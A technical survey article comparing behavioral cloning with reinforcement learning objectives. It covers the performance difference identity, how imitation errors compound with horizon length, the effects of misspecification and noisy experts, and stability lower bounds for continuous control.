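# Behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning objectives: when imitating an expert stops tracking task return

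## The two objectives and the identity that connects them

Behavioral cloning teaches a machine a task by example. An expert, usually a person, performs the task while a recorder logs what the expert sees and does, and a learning algorithm then fits a model that predicts the expert's action from what the expert saw. Reinforcement learning adjusts the machine's behavior to collect more of a numerical reward that scores how the task is going, and it needs no examples. Both methods produce a rule for choosing actions, and engineers often use them for the same job, but they optimize different quantities. A model can therefore get steadily better at predicting the expert while getting no better, or even worse, at the task.

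### A car steered from camera images

A car that steers itself by camera can illustrate the terms. The state, s, is the car's position on the road, its speed and the bend ahead at a given moment. The action, a, is a steering angle. A policy, π, gives a probability to each action in each state, and π* is the expert's policy, here a human driver's. The horizon, T, is the number of steering decisions in one drive, or episode. Each decision receives a reward r(s, a), for instance 1 if the car is on the road and 0 if it is not. The return, J(π), is the average total reward per episode under π. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state from the observation, since a camera image may not show everything that matters. Much of the theory treats the two as the same to keep the formulas short.

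The research also began with driving. In late 1988, Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network he designed to steer a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that took in a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser range image, and had 45 steering outputs representing turns from sharp left to sharp right. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering, rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau already planned to train it on human driving, but warned that the network "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving ...".

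The next version learned from a human driver in about five minutes and reached 20 miles per hour. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that a person who keeps the van in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there. He synthesized the missing examples with software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in quarter-metre steps, and corrected the steering angle to match.

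Later driving systems have the same problem. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that human driving data alone is not sufficient, and again adds shifted and rotated images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two copies of one driving model, both starting near the edge of the road. The copy trained by cloning expert logs steered too little and drifted off the road, while the copy trained by self-play slowed down and returned to its lane. This is a single illustrated case and gives no failure rate, but the paper offers the same explanation as Pomerleau, that expert logs rarely contain such situations.

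### The two objectives side by side

Let d_π be the state distribution of π, that is, how often each state comes up when π drives, averaged over the T decisions. The expert's recordings come from d_π*. Behavioral cloning solves

minimise L(π) = E_{s∼d_π*} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

where ℓ(s, π) is a charge for predicting the expert's action badly in state s. It may be 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, or the squared error in the steering angle. Another common choice is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that π gives to the expert's action, which is the form in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026). The average L(π) is the imitation loss. Reinforcement learning solves

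maximise J(π) = T · E_{s∼d_π, a∼π} [ r(s, a) ]

J replaces the loss in L with a reward and changes the subscript on d, which makes the second problem much harder. In L, the learner's parameters appear only once, inside ℓ, because the expert's recordings stay the same whatever the learner does. In J they appear twice, because changing the policy changes both the action in each state and which states the car gets into.

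Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that the second effect causes problems even without a reward. If we keep the imitation loss but replace d_π* with d_π, the objective is no longer convex in the policy, even where ℓ is convex, so an optimiser is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. There is also no known formula for d_π in a complex environment, so the only way to sample from it is to run π.

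The gradient of the return has the same double dependence inside it. In the form that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use, it is, up to a constant factor, the sum over states and actions of

d_π(s) · ∇π(a | s) · Q_π(s, a)

Here Q_π(s, a) is the return when the car takes action a in state s and π drives from then on. No derivative of d_π appears, because Q_π already accounts for the effect of an action on later states. But estimating Q_π requires rollouts, meaning whole episodes with π in control, whereas computing the gradient of the imitation loss requires only a logged state and the expert's action there.

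### The performance difference identity

An exact formula connects the learner's return to the expert's. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected reward from decision t to the end of the episode if the car takes action a in state s at decision t and the expert drives from then on. Let V_t(s) be the same quantity when the expert also makes decision t. The difference V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) is then the price of one action: the return lost by letting the learner choose once before handing back the wheel. The return gap is the sum of these prices along the learner's own drive:

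J(π*) − J(π) = Σ_{t=1…T} E_{s∼d_π,t, a∼π} [ V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) ]

where d_π,t is the distribution of states at decision t when the learner has driven from the start.

To prove the identity, let J_k be the return when the learner makes the first k decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's return, J_T is the learner's, and the gap J_0 − J_T equals the sum of J_{t−1} − J_t for t from 1 to T, because the intermediate terms cancel. In both J_{t−1} and J_t, the learner makes the first t − 1 decisions, so the car earns the same expected reward up to that point and reaches decision t with the same distribution of states, d_π,t. The expert makes decision t in J_{t−1}, the learner makes it in J_t, and the expert makes all later decisions in both. Their difference is therefore the average of V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) over d_π,t, which is the term in the formula.

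Kakade and Langford proved the identity for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proves the fixed-horizon version using the switching argument above. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a longer proof by recursion.

For example, suppose that T is 100, that the car receives a reward of 1 for every decision it makes on the road, and that the expert never leaves the centre of the lane. The learner copies the expert there, but at each decision it has a 1 percent chance of drifting onto the shoulder, which still counts as road. The expert's recordings contain no decisions made on the shoulder, and at its next decision the learner steers into a ditch that nobody can drive out of. Its error rate on the expert's states is 1 percent, but its return is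 about 64, against the expert's 100. In the identity, the drift adds nothing to this gap, because an expert who took the wheel on the shoulder would steer back without losing any reward. The whole gap of 36 comes from the decision made on the shoulder.

The identity holds for any two policies, so the expert and the learner can trade places in it. The states then come from the expert's recorded drives, but each action is now scored by what happens when the *learner* carries on after it, which the recordings don't contain. Kakade and Langford used this version to identify a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which they call a "measure mismatch". The improvement from a small change to a policy depends on the states that the policy visits now, while how far the policy falls short of the best one depends on the states that the best policy would visit.

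### Recoverability

Recoverability, written u, is the most expected return that any single action can lose. It is the maximum of V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) over all decisions, states and actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) takes the maximum over every state, while Ross and colleagues need only the states that the learner can reach. A low u means that the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss of return.

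If no price exceeds u, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states the *learner* visits, the identity gives at once

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ u · T · ε

Ross and colleagues point out that u can be as large as the horizon in the worst case, but is a small constant when the expert can return to familiar states within a few steps. Low error on the *expert's* states gives only a weaker guarantee, under which the gap can grow with the square of the horizon.

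In the toy drive, u is 98 because a learner that reaches the shoulder at its second decision loses 98 of the 99 points still to come. If the expert can back out of the ditch in three decisions, u drops to 3. The learner's return stays at 64 because the learner never tries to back out and keeps losing a small amount at one decision after another. Recoverability limits the loss from each mistake but doesn't limit the number of mistakes the learner makes.

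### Where the objectives part

The identity counts errors on the states the learner visits, but the imitation loss counts them on the states the expert visits. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a video-game car that learned to steer from screenshots and soon drove off the track. It failed because one small mistake produced images unlike any in the recordings, where another mistake was more likely. Underfitting and overfitting don't explain the failure, since a simple linear model could predict the steering well and its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data. A very large training set did not help either.

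This mismatch disappears when the imitation loss is exactly zero, because a policy that matches the expert in every state the expert reaches never leaves those states and earns the expert's return. Zero loss requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy, a condition called realizability. Bagnell considers this assumption far too strict for most problems. Foster and colleagues adopt it for most of their analysis, with classes up to and including deep networks in mind. Even when realizability holds, training on a finite set of recordings will usually leave some error.

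The imitation loss also gives equal weight to errors that reduce return by very different amounts. Ross and Bagnell imagine a car learning to drive beside a cliff. If it goes straight over the edge, the expert's advice from then on is to keep going straight, which is easy to imitate, so the learner makes only one error in the whole drive. Collecting data on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, would not remove this problem, because the error count would still be low. In the identity, that one error counts for all the reward the car could still have earned.

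Finally, the expert being imitated may not be optimal. Foster and colleagues stress that theirs is an arbitrary policy. If the human driver brakes too early before every bend, a learner that brakes at the right moment is penalized in L, but V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) is negative for that action and the learner's return can exceed the expert's.

An expert can also rely on skill that the learner cannot match. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs when a longer, safer road leads to the same place. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, the learner should take the longer one. They raise this as a weakness of their own method, which scores actions by how well the expert would do afterwards, but it also applies to cloning, since the expert's recordings all take the narrow road.

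### Why practitioners imitate all the same

Imitation needs no reward function. Foster and colleagues note that in many domains, such as robotic grasping, demonstrating the behavior is simple but writing a reward that produces it is hard. Even the toy reward would fail if the car also controlled its speed, because the car could park on the road and still receive the maximum reward.

Imitation needs no exploration either. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random takes on the order of 10^15 steps to first reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. One demonstration would contain a path to the goal only a few dozen steps long.

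Cloning can also run entirely on logged data. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) considers it a major disadvantage of reinforcement learning that the network must interact with the environment and fail repeatedly before it learns, which is a serious problem on public roads. The survey adds that a network trained on human driving is not expected to fail after training, but this is too optimistic, for the reason Pomerleau gave in the 1980s.

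Developers still start with imitation and then collect the experience it lacks. The driving model in *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026) first learns from large-scale expert driving data. Its second round of training uses 11,162 segments from the streets of Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai in which the human supervisor had to take over.

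## How small errors grow with the length of the task

A cloned policy that makes one error in a thousand decisions may still fail often on a long task. A longer episode gives it more chances to err and leaves more steps for an early error to affect. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, combined the two effects in a bound that grows with the square of the episode length. Later work showed that the growth is linear rather than quadratic if the learner can represent the expert exactly and a few other conditions hold.

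### The quadratic bound

Suppose that each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1 and that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. If the learner picks a different action on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ T² · ε

To prove this, we can let the expert drive while the learner names the action it would take at each decision. Over T decisions the two disagree Tε times on average, so the probability that they disagree at least once is at most Tε. If they never disagree, the learner would have driven the same way and earned the same reward. If they disagree, the learner might have lost the whole reward, which is at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most T²ε. The proof in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* by Syed and Schapire divides episodes in the same way.

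Behavioral cloning's T²ε bound on lost return is uninformative once Tε reaches 1, because no policy can lose more than T. DAgger's guarantee grows linearly with T when the expert can recover from errors, but its ε is the error rate on states the learner visits rather than states the expert visits.

### Tasks that reach the quadratic rate

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example that attains the bound. Ross and colleagues quote its formula, which becomes J(π) = (1 − εT) · J(π*) when costs are converted to rewards. If the expert earns 1 at every decision, the gap is exactly T²ε. A policy has this gap if it errs only at the first decision, with probability εT, and earns nothing for the rest of the episode after an error. Its average error rate over T decisions is still ε.

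Errors that fall evenly over the episode do about half as much damage. Take a task in which the learner errs with probability ε at each decision and earns nothing from its first error on. The first error comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs the reward of that decision and all later ones, so the expected loss is

Σ_{t=1…T} ε · (1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1)

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use this sum in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to explain the quadratic rate informally. With ε = 0.001, the learner loses 4.9 steps of reward on average when T is 100 and 18.8 when T is 200. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss because the first error is about twice as likely to happen, and the learner loses about twice as many steps when it does. If the learner lost only one step per error, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

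Kääriäinen had found the same growth in 2006 for programs that predict a sequence one item at a time. During training the program sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output. Ross and colleagues quote the expected number of mistakes for a program with error rate ε as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula gives the expected number of wrong outputs in a sequence with two possible values, where an error makes every later output wrong until a second error flips the sequence back. The output at position t is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and summing this over all positions gives the formula. While Tε is small, the total grows in proportion to T²ε. In a very long sequence, about half the outputs are wrong, the same as with random guessing.

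Expected losses at an error rate of 0.001:

| Horizon T | Nothing earned after the first error | Kääriäinen's sequence | Each error costs one step | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 284 | 1 | 1,000 |

### From an error rate to a number of demonstrations

All these calculations assume a policy with a given error rate. In practice, a developer starts with a set of demonstrations, and the error rate depends on what the policy learns from them. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning performs perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single expert episode. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with error rate ε can perform, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

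The older analysis combines two results to bound the gap in return. Let Π be the policy class, the set of policies that training can produce, and let |Π| be its size. (Similar results hold for infinite classes, with a different measure of size.) If the class contains the expert, n demonstrations reduce the error rate to about log|Π|/n. Substituting this into the quadratic bound gives a gap of up to T² · log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues observe that neither step can be improved on its own, but that the two worst cases do not occur together. For a deterministic expert, they prove that cloning with the log loss has a gap of at most about T · log|Π|/n.

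The reason is easiest to see when every policy in the class Π is deterministic. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The gap in return is then at most Tρ. A policy with a given ρ agrees with the expert on all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). Cloning can discard any policy that disagrees even once. With high probability, the remaining policies all have a ρ of at most about log|Π|/n, which does not depend on the horizon T.

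The second factor of T disappears because longer demonstrations are also more informative. If a policy's errors are spread evenly over the episode, an episode contains an error with probability roughly Tε, so longer demonstrations reveal the errors after fewer episodes, and training reduces ε to about 1/(nT). If the errors are all concentrated in a few unusual episodes, training may leave ε near 1/n, but only a fraction ε of episodes goes wrong, rather than Tε. The loss is about T/n in both cases, ignoring the size of the policy class. This reasoning applies only when the learner can match the expert's actions exactly. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds that hold even for arbitrarily long demonstrations.

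Realizability guarantees that at least one policy, the expert's own, remains after the elimination. Without realizability, every policy in the class may disagree with the expert somewhere, in which case training can only produce an imperfect policy.

### What the log loss adds

Most learned policies assign probabilities to actions, so a single disagreement does not rule them out. The log loss extends the argument to these policies. Its sum over an episode is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would have taken all the expert's actions in the recorded states. Minimising the total over all episodes selects the policy under which the recorded episodes are most likely, which is maximum likelihood estimation with each whole episode as one sample.

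Classical results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the learner's distribution of episodes can be from the expert's. They measure this by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)²

where the sum runs over all possible episodes, and P and Q are an episode's probabilities under the two policies. The distance is 0 if the policies produce the same episodes equally often and 2 if they have no episode in common. If the class contains the expert, D² is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. Foster and colleagues prove that for a deterministic expert the return gap is at most 4R · D², where R is the most reward that an episode can pay. Together these give

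J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With 1,000 demonstrations and a class of a million policies, the learner loses at most about 15 percent of R, with 99 percent confidence, at any horizon. If every decision can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so this limit grows linearly with the horizon. The limit does not depend on the horizon if the only reward is a single point for finishing the task, because R is then 1.

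The proof has to move from the states the learner visits to those the expert visits, and this step usually adds a factor of T. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor by counting disagreements per episode. The probability of at least one disagreement is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both act identically until they first disagree.

Minimizing the number of wrong actions instead of the log loss gives the same rate if the class contains only deterministic policies and training reaches zero error. But if training leaves an error rate of ε on the recorded decisions, the gap can again be as large as RTε. A log loss that exceeds its minimum by ε adds only about Rε to the gap, but this excess is a total over the episode, while the error rate is an average per decision. If the log loss is too high by a fixed amount at *every* decision, the total excess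 is T times that amount, and with a reward at every decision the quadratic growth returns. The same average loss per decision therefore gives a weaker guarantee at longer horizons.

### Separate policies for each step

The linear rate also depends on log|Π| staying fixed as the horizon grows. It stays fixed if one network with one set of parameters makes all the decisions. If the learner has a separate policy for each of the T decisions, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the gap can grow with T² again.

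This is why the linear result does not contradict the earlier one by Rajaraman and colleagues, who studied tabular problems. In a tabular problem, the set of states, S, is finite, and the learner keeps a separate entry for each state at each decision. With N demonstrations, cloning a deterministic expert has an expected gap of at most about |S| · T²/N, and no algorithm can improve on that order of growth in the worst case. The gap comes from states that no demonstration reached. At each decision, the expert has a chance of up to about |S|/N of being in such a state. A learner in one of these states has to guess, and in the worst-case task a wrong guess leads to further errors.

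Rajaraman and colleagues found that knowing the dynamics, for example from an accurate simulator, can reduce the gap's growth from T² to T^(3/2), with the same dependence on |S| and N. Their algorithm copies the expert on the states in the data and, on the other states, chooses actions that bring its overall behavior close to the expert's. Even with known dynamics, no algorithm can do better than linear growth in T in the worst case.

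Foster and colleagues argue that the linear result is more relevant in practice because nearly all empirical work on imitation learning shares parameters across decisions.

### Experts who act at random

If an expert always turns left at a fork, one drive rules out every policy that turns right. If the expert turns left 60 percent of the time, one drive rules out almost no policies, and the learner has to estimate the 60 percent from how often each turn occurs. Over n drives, the error of that estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, much more slowly than 1/n.

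For stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues therefore prove a gap of at most about

√(σ² · log|Π| / n) + T · log|Π| / n

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices matter. It is the expected sum, over an episode driven by the expert, of (V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a))², the squared price of each action the expert takes. A deterministic expert has a σ² of zero. In the worst case σ² is as large as T², and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the gap below a fixed size grows with T², even with shared parameters. If no single action can raise or lower the return by more than a constant, σ² grows only in proportion to T, and so does the number of demonstrations.

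A high error rate can also be harmless when the expert is stochastic. Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert who picks at random between two actions in every state. A deterministic learner disagrees with this expert half the time but loses no reward, because both actions must be optimal. In general, they bound the gap in return between expert and learner by 2√ε · T², for rewards of at most 1 per decision. For a near-optimal expert, they replace this with 4ε · T³ plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy. This bound grows faster with the horizon T, but its first term is proportional to the error rate ε rather than to √ε.

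### What interaction with the expert can add

If cloning can achieve linear growth, interactive methods have less to improve. Foster and colleagues prove that for any n and T there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/n. This holds even if the algorithm can query the expert on the states it visits, and even though no single wrong action lowers the return by more than 1.

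Suppose, for example, that one episode in n takes place on an unfamiliar road, where the expert always keeps to one side and each decision on the wrong side loses a point. There is a 37 percent chance that n demonstrations never include this road. The learner then has to guess the side, and a wrong guess loses T points whenever the road comes up. Querying the expert during the learner's own drives would not help, because those drives reach the road no more often than the expert's do.

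The theorem covers the worst case over all tasks, so interaction can still help on particular ones. When each decision has its own policy and the expert can recover from errors, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces the T² in the bound with uT, up to logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with only two decisions, in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule. A cloned policy has to learn that rule, while an interactive learner can get the first action wrong and learn the much simpler correction at the second decision. In another example, a state that the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert is following. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state learns the answer almost at once, but DAgger does not and gains nothing from interaction. Foster and colleagues describe these examples as somewhat contrived.

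### Experiments in which the learner can represent the expert

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by cloning neural network experts into networks with the same architecture but new random weights, which ensures that the learner can represent the expert. The two main tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by controlling its joints, and Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. They made the experts in these tasks deterministic and varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps.

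Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 in total at every horizon. On this scale, the theory predicts that the gap between the expert's return and the imitator's should not grow with the horizon. As the horizon increased, the gap stayed roughly flat for Walker2d and shrank somewhat for Beamrider. They conjecture that longer episodes helped because each contains more recorded decisions.

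In their language experiment, a small GPT-2-style transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing every bracket in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the gap did grow with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, so that the learner needs a larger policy class. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of a network's complexity, also increases with length. Both trends also appeared, more weakly, in a toy car game. The explanation fits the theory, but length and complexity increased together in these experiments, so the results cannot separate their effects.

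Cloning with squared error worked about as well as cloning with the log loss on Walker2d and the car game. These experiments are therefore evidence that errors need not compound when the learner can represent the expert, but weaker evidence that the log loss is the reason.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result on similar tasks. They trained experts with access to the simulator's full state to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The learner saw only the last three observations, which do not always determine the state, so it could not always reproduce the expert's choices. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs at each setting. They scaled total reward to at most 1 and divided the gap by the learner's average error in predicting the expert's actions.

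On this scale, the cloned policies' gap rose strongly with the horizon. A linear rise here means that the unscaled gap grows with T² times the prediction error, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. The rise was weaker for DAgger, probably because it learns to recover from mistakes. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, meaning that the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations. The comparison with Foster and colleagues is not controlled, since the tasks and training details also differ.

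A theoretical example makes this explanation plausible. Suppose training can produce only two policies and an episode has 100 decisions. Policy A matches the expert perfectly except in the 1 percent of episodes with fog, where it gives the expert's action a probability of only 1 percent at every decision. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 96 percent everywhere. The average log loss per episode is 4.6 for A and 4.1 for B, so cloning selects B, and more demonstrations only make this choice more certain. But if the first error ends all reward, A earns about 99 points out of 100 and B earns about 24. If training could also produce the expert's own policy, which has a log loss of zero, cloning would select that policy instead.

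Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze the general problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure each policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert and divide the learned policy's distance by that of the best policy in the class. In the example, B's distance is 87 times A's. They prove that with the log loss this ratio can grow in proportion to T, however many demonstrations there are. The ratio also depends on how small a probability the policies can give to an action that the expert takes. If that probability can be zero, the ratio has no upper bound.

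Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better training method could avoid the problem. The demonstrations contain enough information to do so, because a method that compares pairs of policies by the probability they give to whole episodes keeps the ratio below a constant at any horizon. But it must solve a minimisation and a maximisation at once over all the policies, which is impractical for large classes. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each decision, as cloning and ordinary language-model training do, has a ratio that grows at least linearly with T in the worst case. The proof uses a class with separate policies for each step and a very small mismatch (the best possible distance is 2^(−T)), so it does not show how much of this growth occurs at the larger mismatches found in practice.

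Efficient algorithms may also be unable to avoid this growth with T. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simplified language model that computes each token's probability from fixed features. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for this model. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the ratio by any chosen constant factor, but the running time increases steeply with that factor.

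How much misspecification matters also depends on how one measures it. Foster and colleagues show that if the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε per decision, the part of the gap due to misspecification can be as large as RTε, or T²ε with a reward at every decision. If instead the policy's distribution over whole episodes is close to the expert's in chi-squared divergence, a strict measure, this part of the gap has no extra factor of T. That condition is hard to meet in long tasks. Song and colleagues construct a case in which each observation is misleading with probability δ and the state changes completely at random between decisions, so earlier observations don't help. Even the best available policy then differs from the expert over an episode by an amount proportional to δT, until the difference reaches its maximum.

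Whether cloning's errors compound therefore depends most on realizability. The linear guarantee also requires shared parameters and a deterministic expert. Developers can usually arrange for both, but they often cannot give the learner everything the expert used. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions human demonstrators who sense more than the robot they are teaching, and large language models whose answers developers use to train smaller ones.

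### Noisy demonstrations

Misspecification does not explain every case where cloning falls behind. Sriraman and colleagues point out that language models trained on a teacher's feedback on their own outputs often do better than models trained on the teacher's outputs, even when the two models have the same architecture. They propose that the teacher is a noisy version of a clean expert, the policy developers want. At each decision, the teacher follows the clean expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action from some other distribution.

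If noise corrupts each of the expert's decisions with probability η, an episode of T decisions is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^T, so long clean episodes are very rare. For a learner that has only recorded episodes, the number of episodes needed to match the clean expert can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−T), even when its policy class contains that expert and it knows the noise distribution. When η is 5 percent, (1 − η)^(−T) is about 170 for 100 decisions and 28,500 for 200. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in states it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of T.

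Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task, adding 31 numbers modulo 7, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They added noise by replacing 20 percent of the expert's actions in the first task and by making its sampling more random in the second. Their interactive method was about as good as cloning when the expert had no added noise, and much better when it did.

Noise in the expert causes a different failure from misspecification. A cloned policy that can represent the noisy expert will still match its return, without adding compounding errors of its own. But the expert's errors already compound over a long task, and cloning reproduces them.

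## Why continuous control can be worse

The best guarantees for cloning depend on the learner taking exactly the same action as the expert. This is reasonable to expect when an action is a move in a video game or the next bracket in a string. But a steering angle or the position of a robot's hand can take any value in a range, so a learner can get very close to the expert's action without ever matching it exactly. In the worst case, these small differences grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

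### Measuring error by distance

Suppose the expert's steering angle depends smoothly on the car's position in the lane, and the recordings give the expert's angle at n positions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that n examples are enough to learn such a function to within about 1/n. But at a new position, the learner still misses the expert's exact angle with probability 1.

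The error rate ε is therefore 1 no matter how good the learner is, so the bound T²ε is uninformative. The log-loss guarantee also fails, because it requires the learner to produce some of the same episodes as the expert, and here they have none in common. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces small errors, which can also grow exponentially.

A natural replacement for the error rate is the distance between the two actions. The performance difference identity, with expert and learner trading places, then gives

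J(π*) − J(π) ≤ L · Σ_{t=1…T} E_{s∼d_π*,t} ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖

where L is the most that the learner's later return can change per unit of change in one action. If L is moderate, a small imitation loss guarantees a small return gap. But L depends on what happens when the *learner* carries on after the change, and a learner that magnifies its own deviations can have an enormous L.

### Stability

Control theorists call a system stable if disturbances fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version, exponential stability. Imagine running the same system twice, from starting states s_1 and s'_1 and with actions a_k and a'_k. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two runs,

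‖s_{t+1} − s'_{t+1}‖ ≤ C · ρ^t · ‖s_1 − s'_1‖ + Σ_{k=1…t} C · ρ^(t−k) · ‖a_k − a'_k‖

Apart from the constant C, the influence of every past difference between the runs shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. If C is 1 and ρ is 0.9, an error of one unit in every action moves the state by at most 10 units, however long the run lasts.

A system is open-loop stable if disturbances fade under a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the state, as they do for a ball in a bowl. It is closed-loop stable if disturbances fade when a particular policy chooses actions based on the state. A bicycle is unstable in open loop, but a competent rider can keep it upright.

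If the system is stable in closed loop with the learner, L is moderate and errors do not compound. But a system that is stable under the expert may not be stable under the learner, and the learner cannot check this without information about how the system responds to its actions.

### A small error in the feedback gain

Take a car whose distance from the lane centre, s, grows by 10 percent per decision if nobody steers:

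s_{t+1} = 1.1 · s_t + a_t

The expert and the learner both start 10 centimetres from the centre. The expert corrects by a = −0.12 · s, so its distance from the centre shrinks by 2% per decision. The learner has a slightly smaller gain, a = −0.08 · s, so its distance grows by 2% per decision.

On the expert's recordings, the learner's largest error is 4 millimetres, at the first decision, and its mean squared error over 200 decisions is 0.000002 square metres. This loss is tiny because the expert spends most of the episode near the centre, where a wrong gain hardly changes the action. When the learner drives, it is 5.2 metres from the centre after 200 decisions, while the expert is within 2 millimetres of the centre. After 400 decisions, the learner would be 275 metres away.

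This calculation shows how a policy with a low loss can behave, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. In this example, a single noiseless recording determines the expert's gain exactly. The car also drifts away without control, so failure is unsurprising. The lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues prove is stronger because the right gain cannot be determined from the recordings and the system settles without control.

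### Two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

Their construction uses a pair of systems, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, a and b. With one choice of the construction's free parameter, the next state is:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's a | Expert's b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.4x + 0.6y + a | −0.6x + 0.2y + b | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.6x |
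| System 2 | −0.9x + 0.6y + a | 0.2y + b | 0.9x − 0.6y | 0 |

Both systems are stable in open loop, and each is stable in closed loop with its own expert. Each expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y by 80 percent per step. If each expert controls the other system instead, x more than doubles at every step.

Now suppose every demonstration of this behavior starts with x = 0. The expert keeps x at zero, so the recordings from both systems look identical, with a = −0.6y, b = 0 and y shrinking. They don't show how to react when x is not zero. A learner that matches them must still react in some way, say with a = g · x − 0.6y for some gain g. In system 1, x stays under control only if g is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if g is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of g works for both, and the best compromise, g = −0.25, makes x grow by 15 percent per step in either system.

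A learner that does nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves, but it would fail to imitate the expert's reaction to y.

Something must also move the learner off x = 0. In the full construction, half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows a complicated curve and lands exactly on zero. The learner can only estimate this curve to within some error ε_n, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n increases. It therefore lands slightly off zero, and its own feedback then magnifies the deviation.

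Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a family of such tasks, cloning can bring the imitation loss down to about ε_n, but that on at least one task the return gap is at least a constant times

min(1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(M · L_π²))

where L_π and M limit how steep and how curved the learner's policy can be. The factor 1.05^T doubles every 14 decisions. It is about 130 at 100 decisions and 17,000 at 200.

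### What the lower bound covers

The bound applies to any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations and returns a policy with three properties:

- It is smooth: its average action changes gradually with the state.
- It is Markovian: it chooses each action from the current state alone, without memory or a clock.
- Any noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

An ordinary neural network trained with squared error usually fits this description, and so does one that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size. The noise does not help because two runs with the same noise still drift apart exactly as they would without it.

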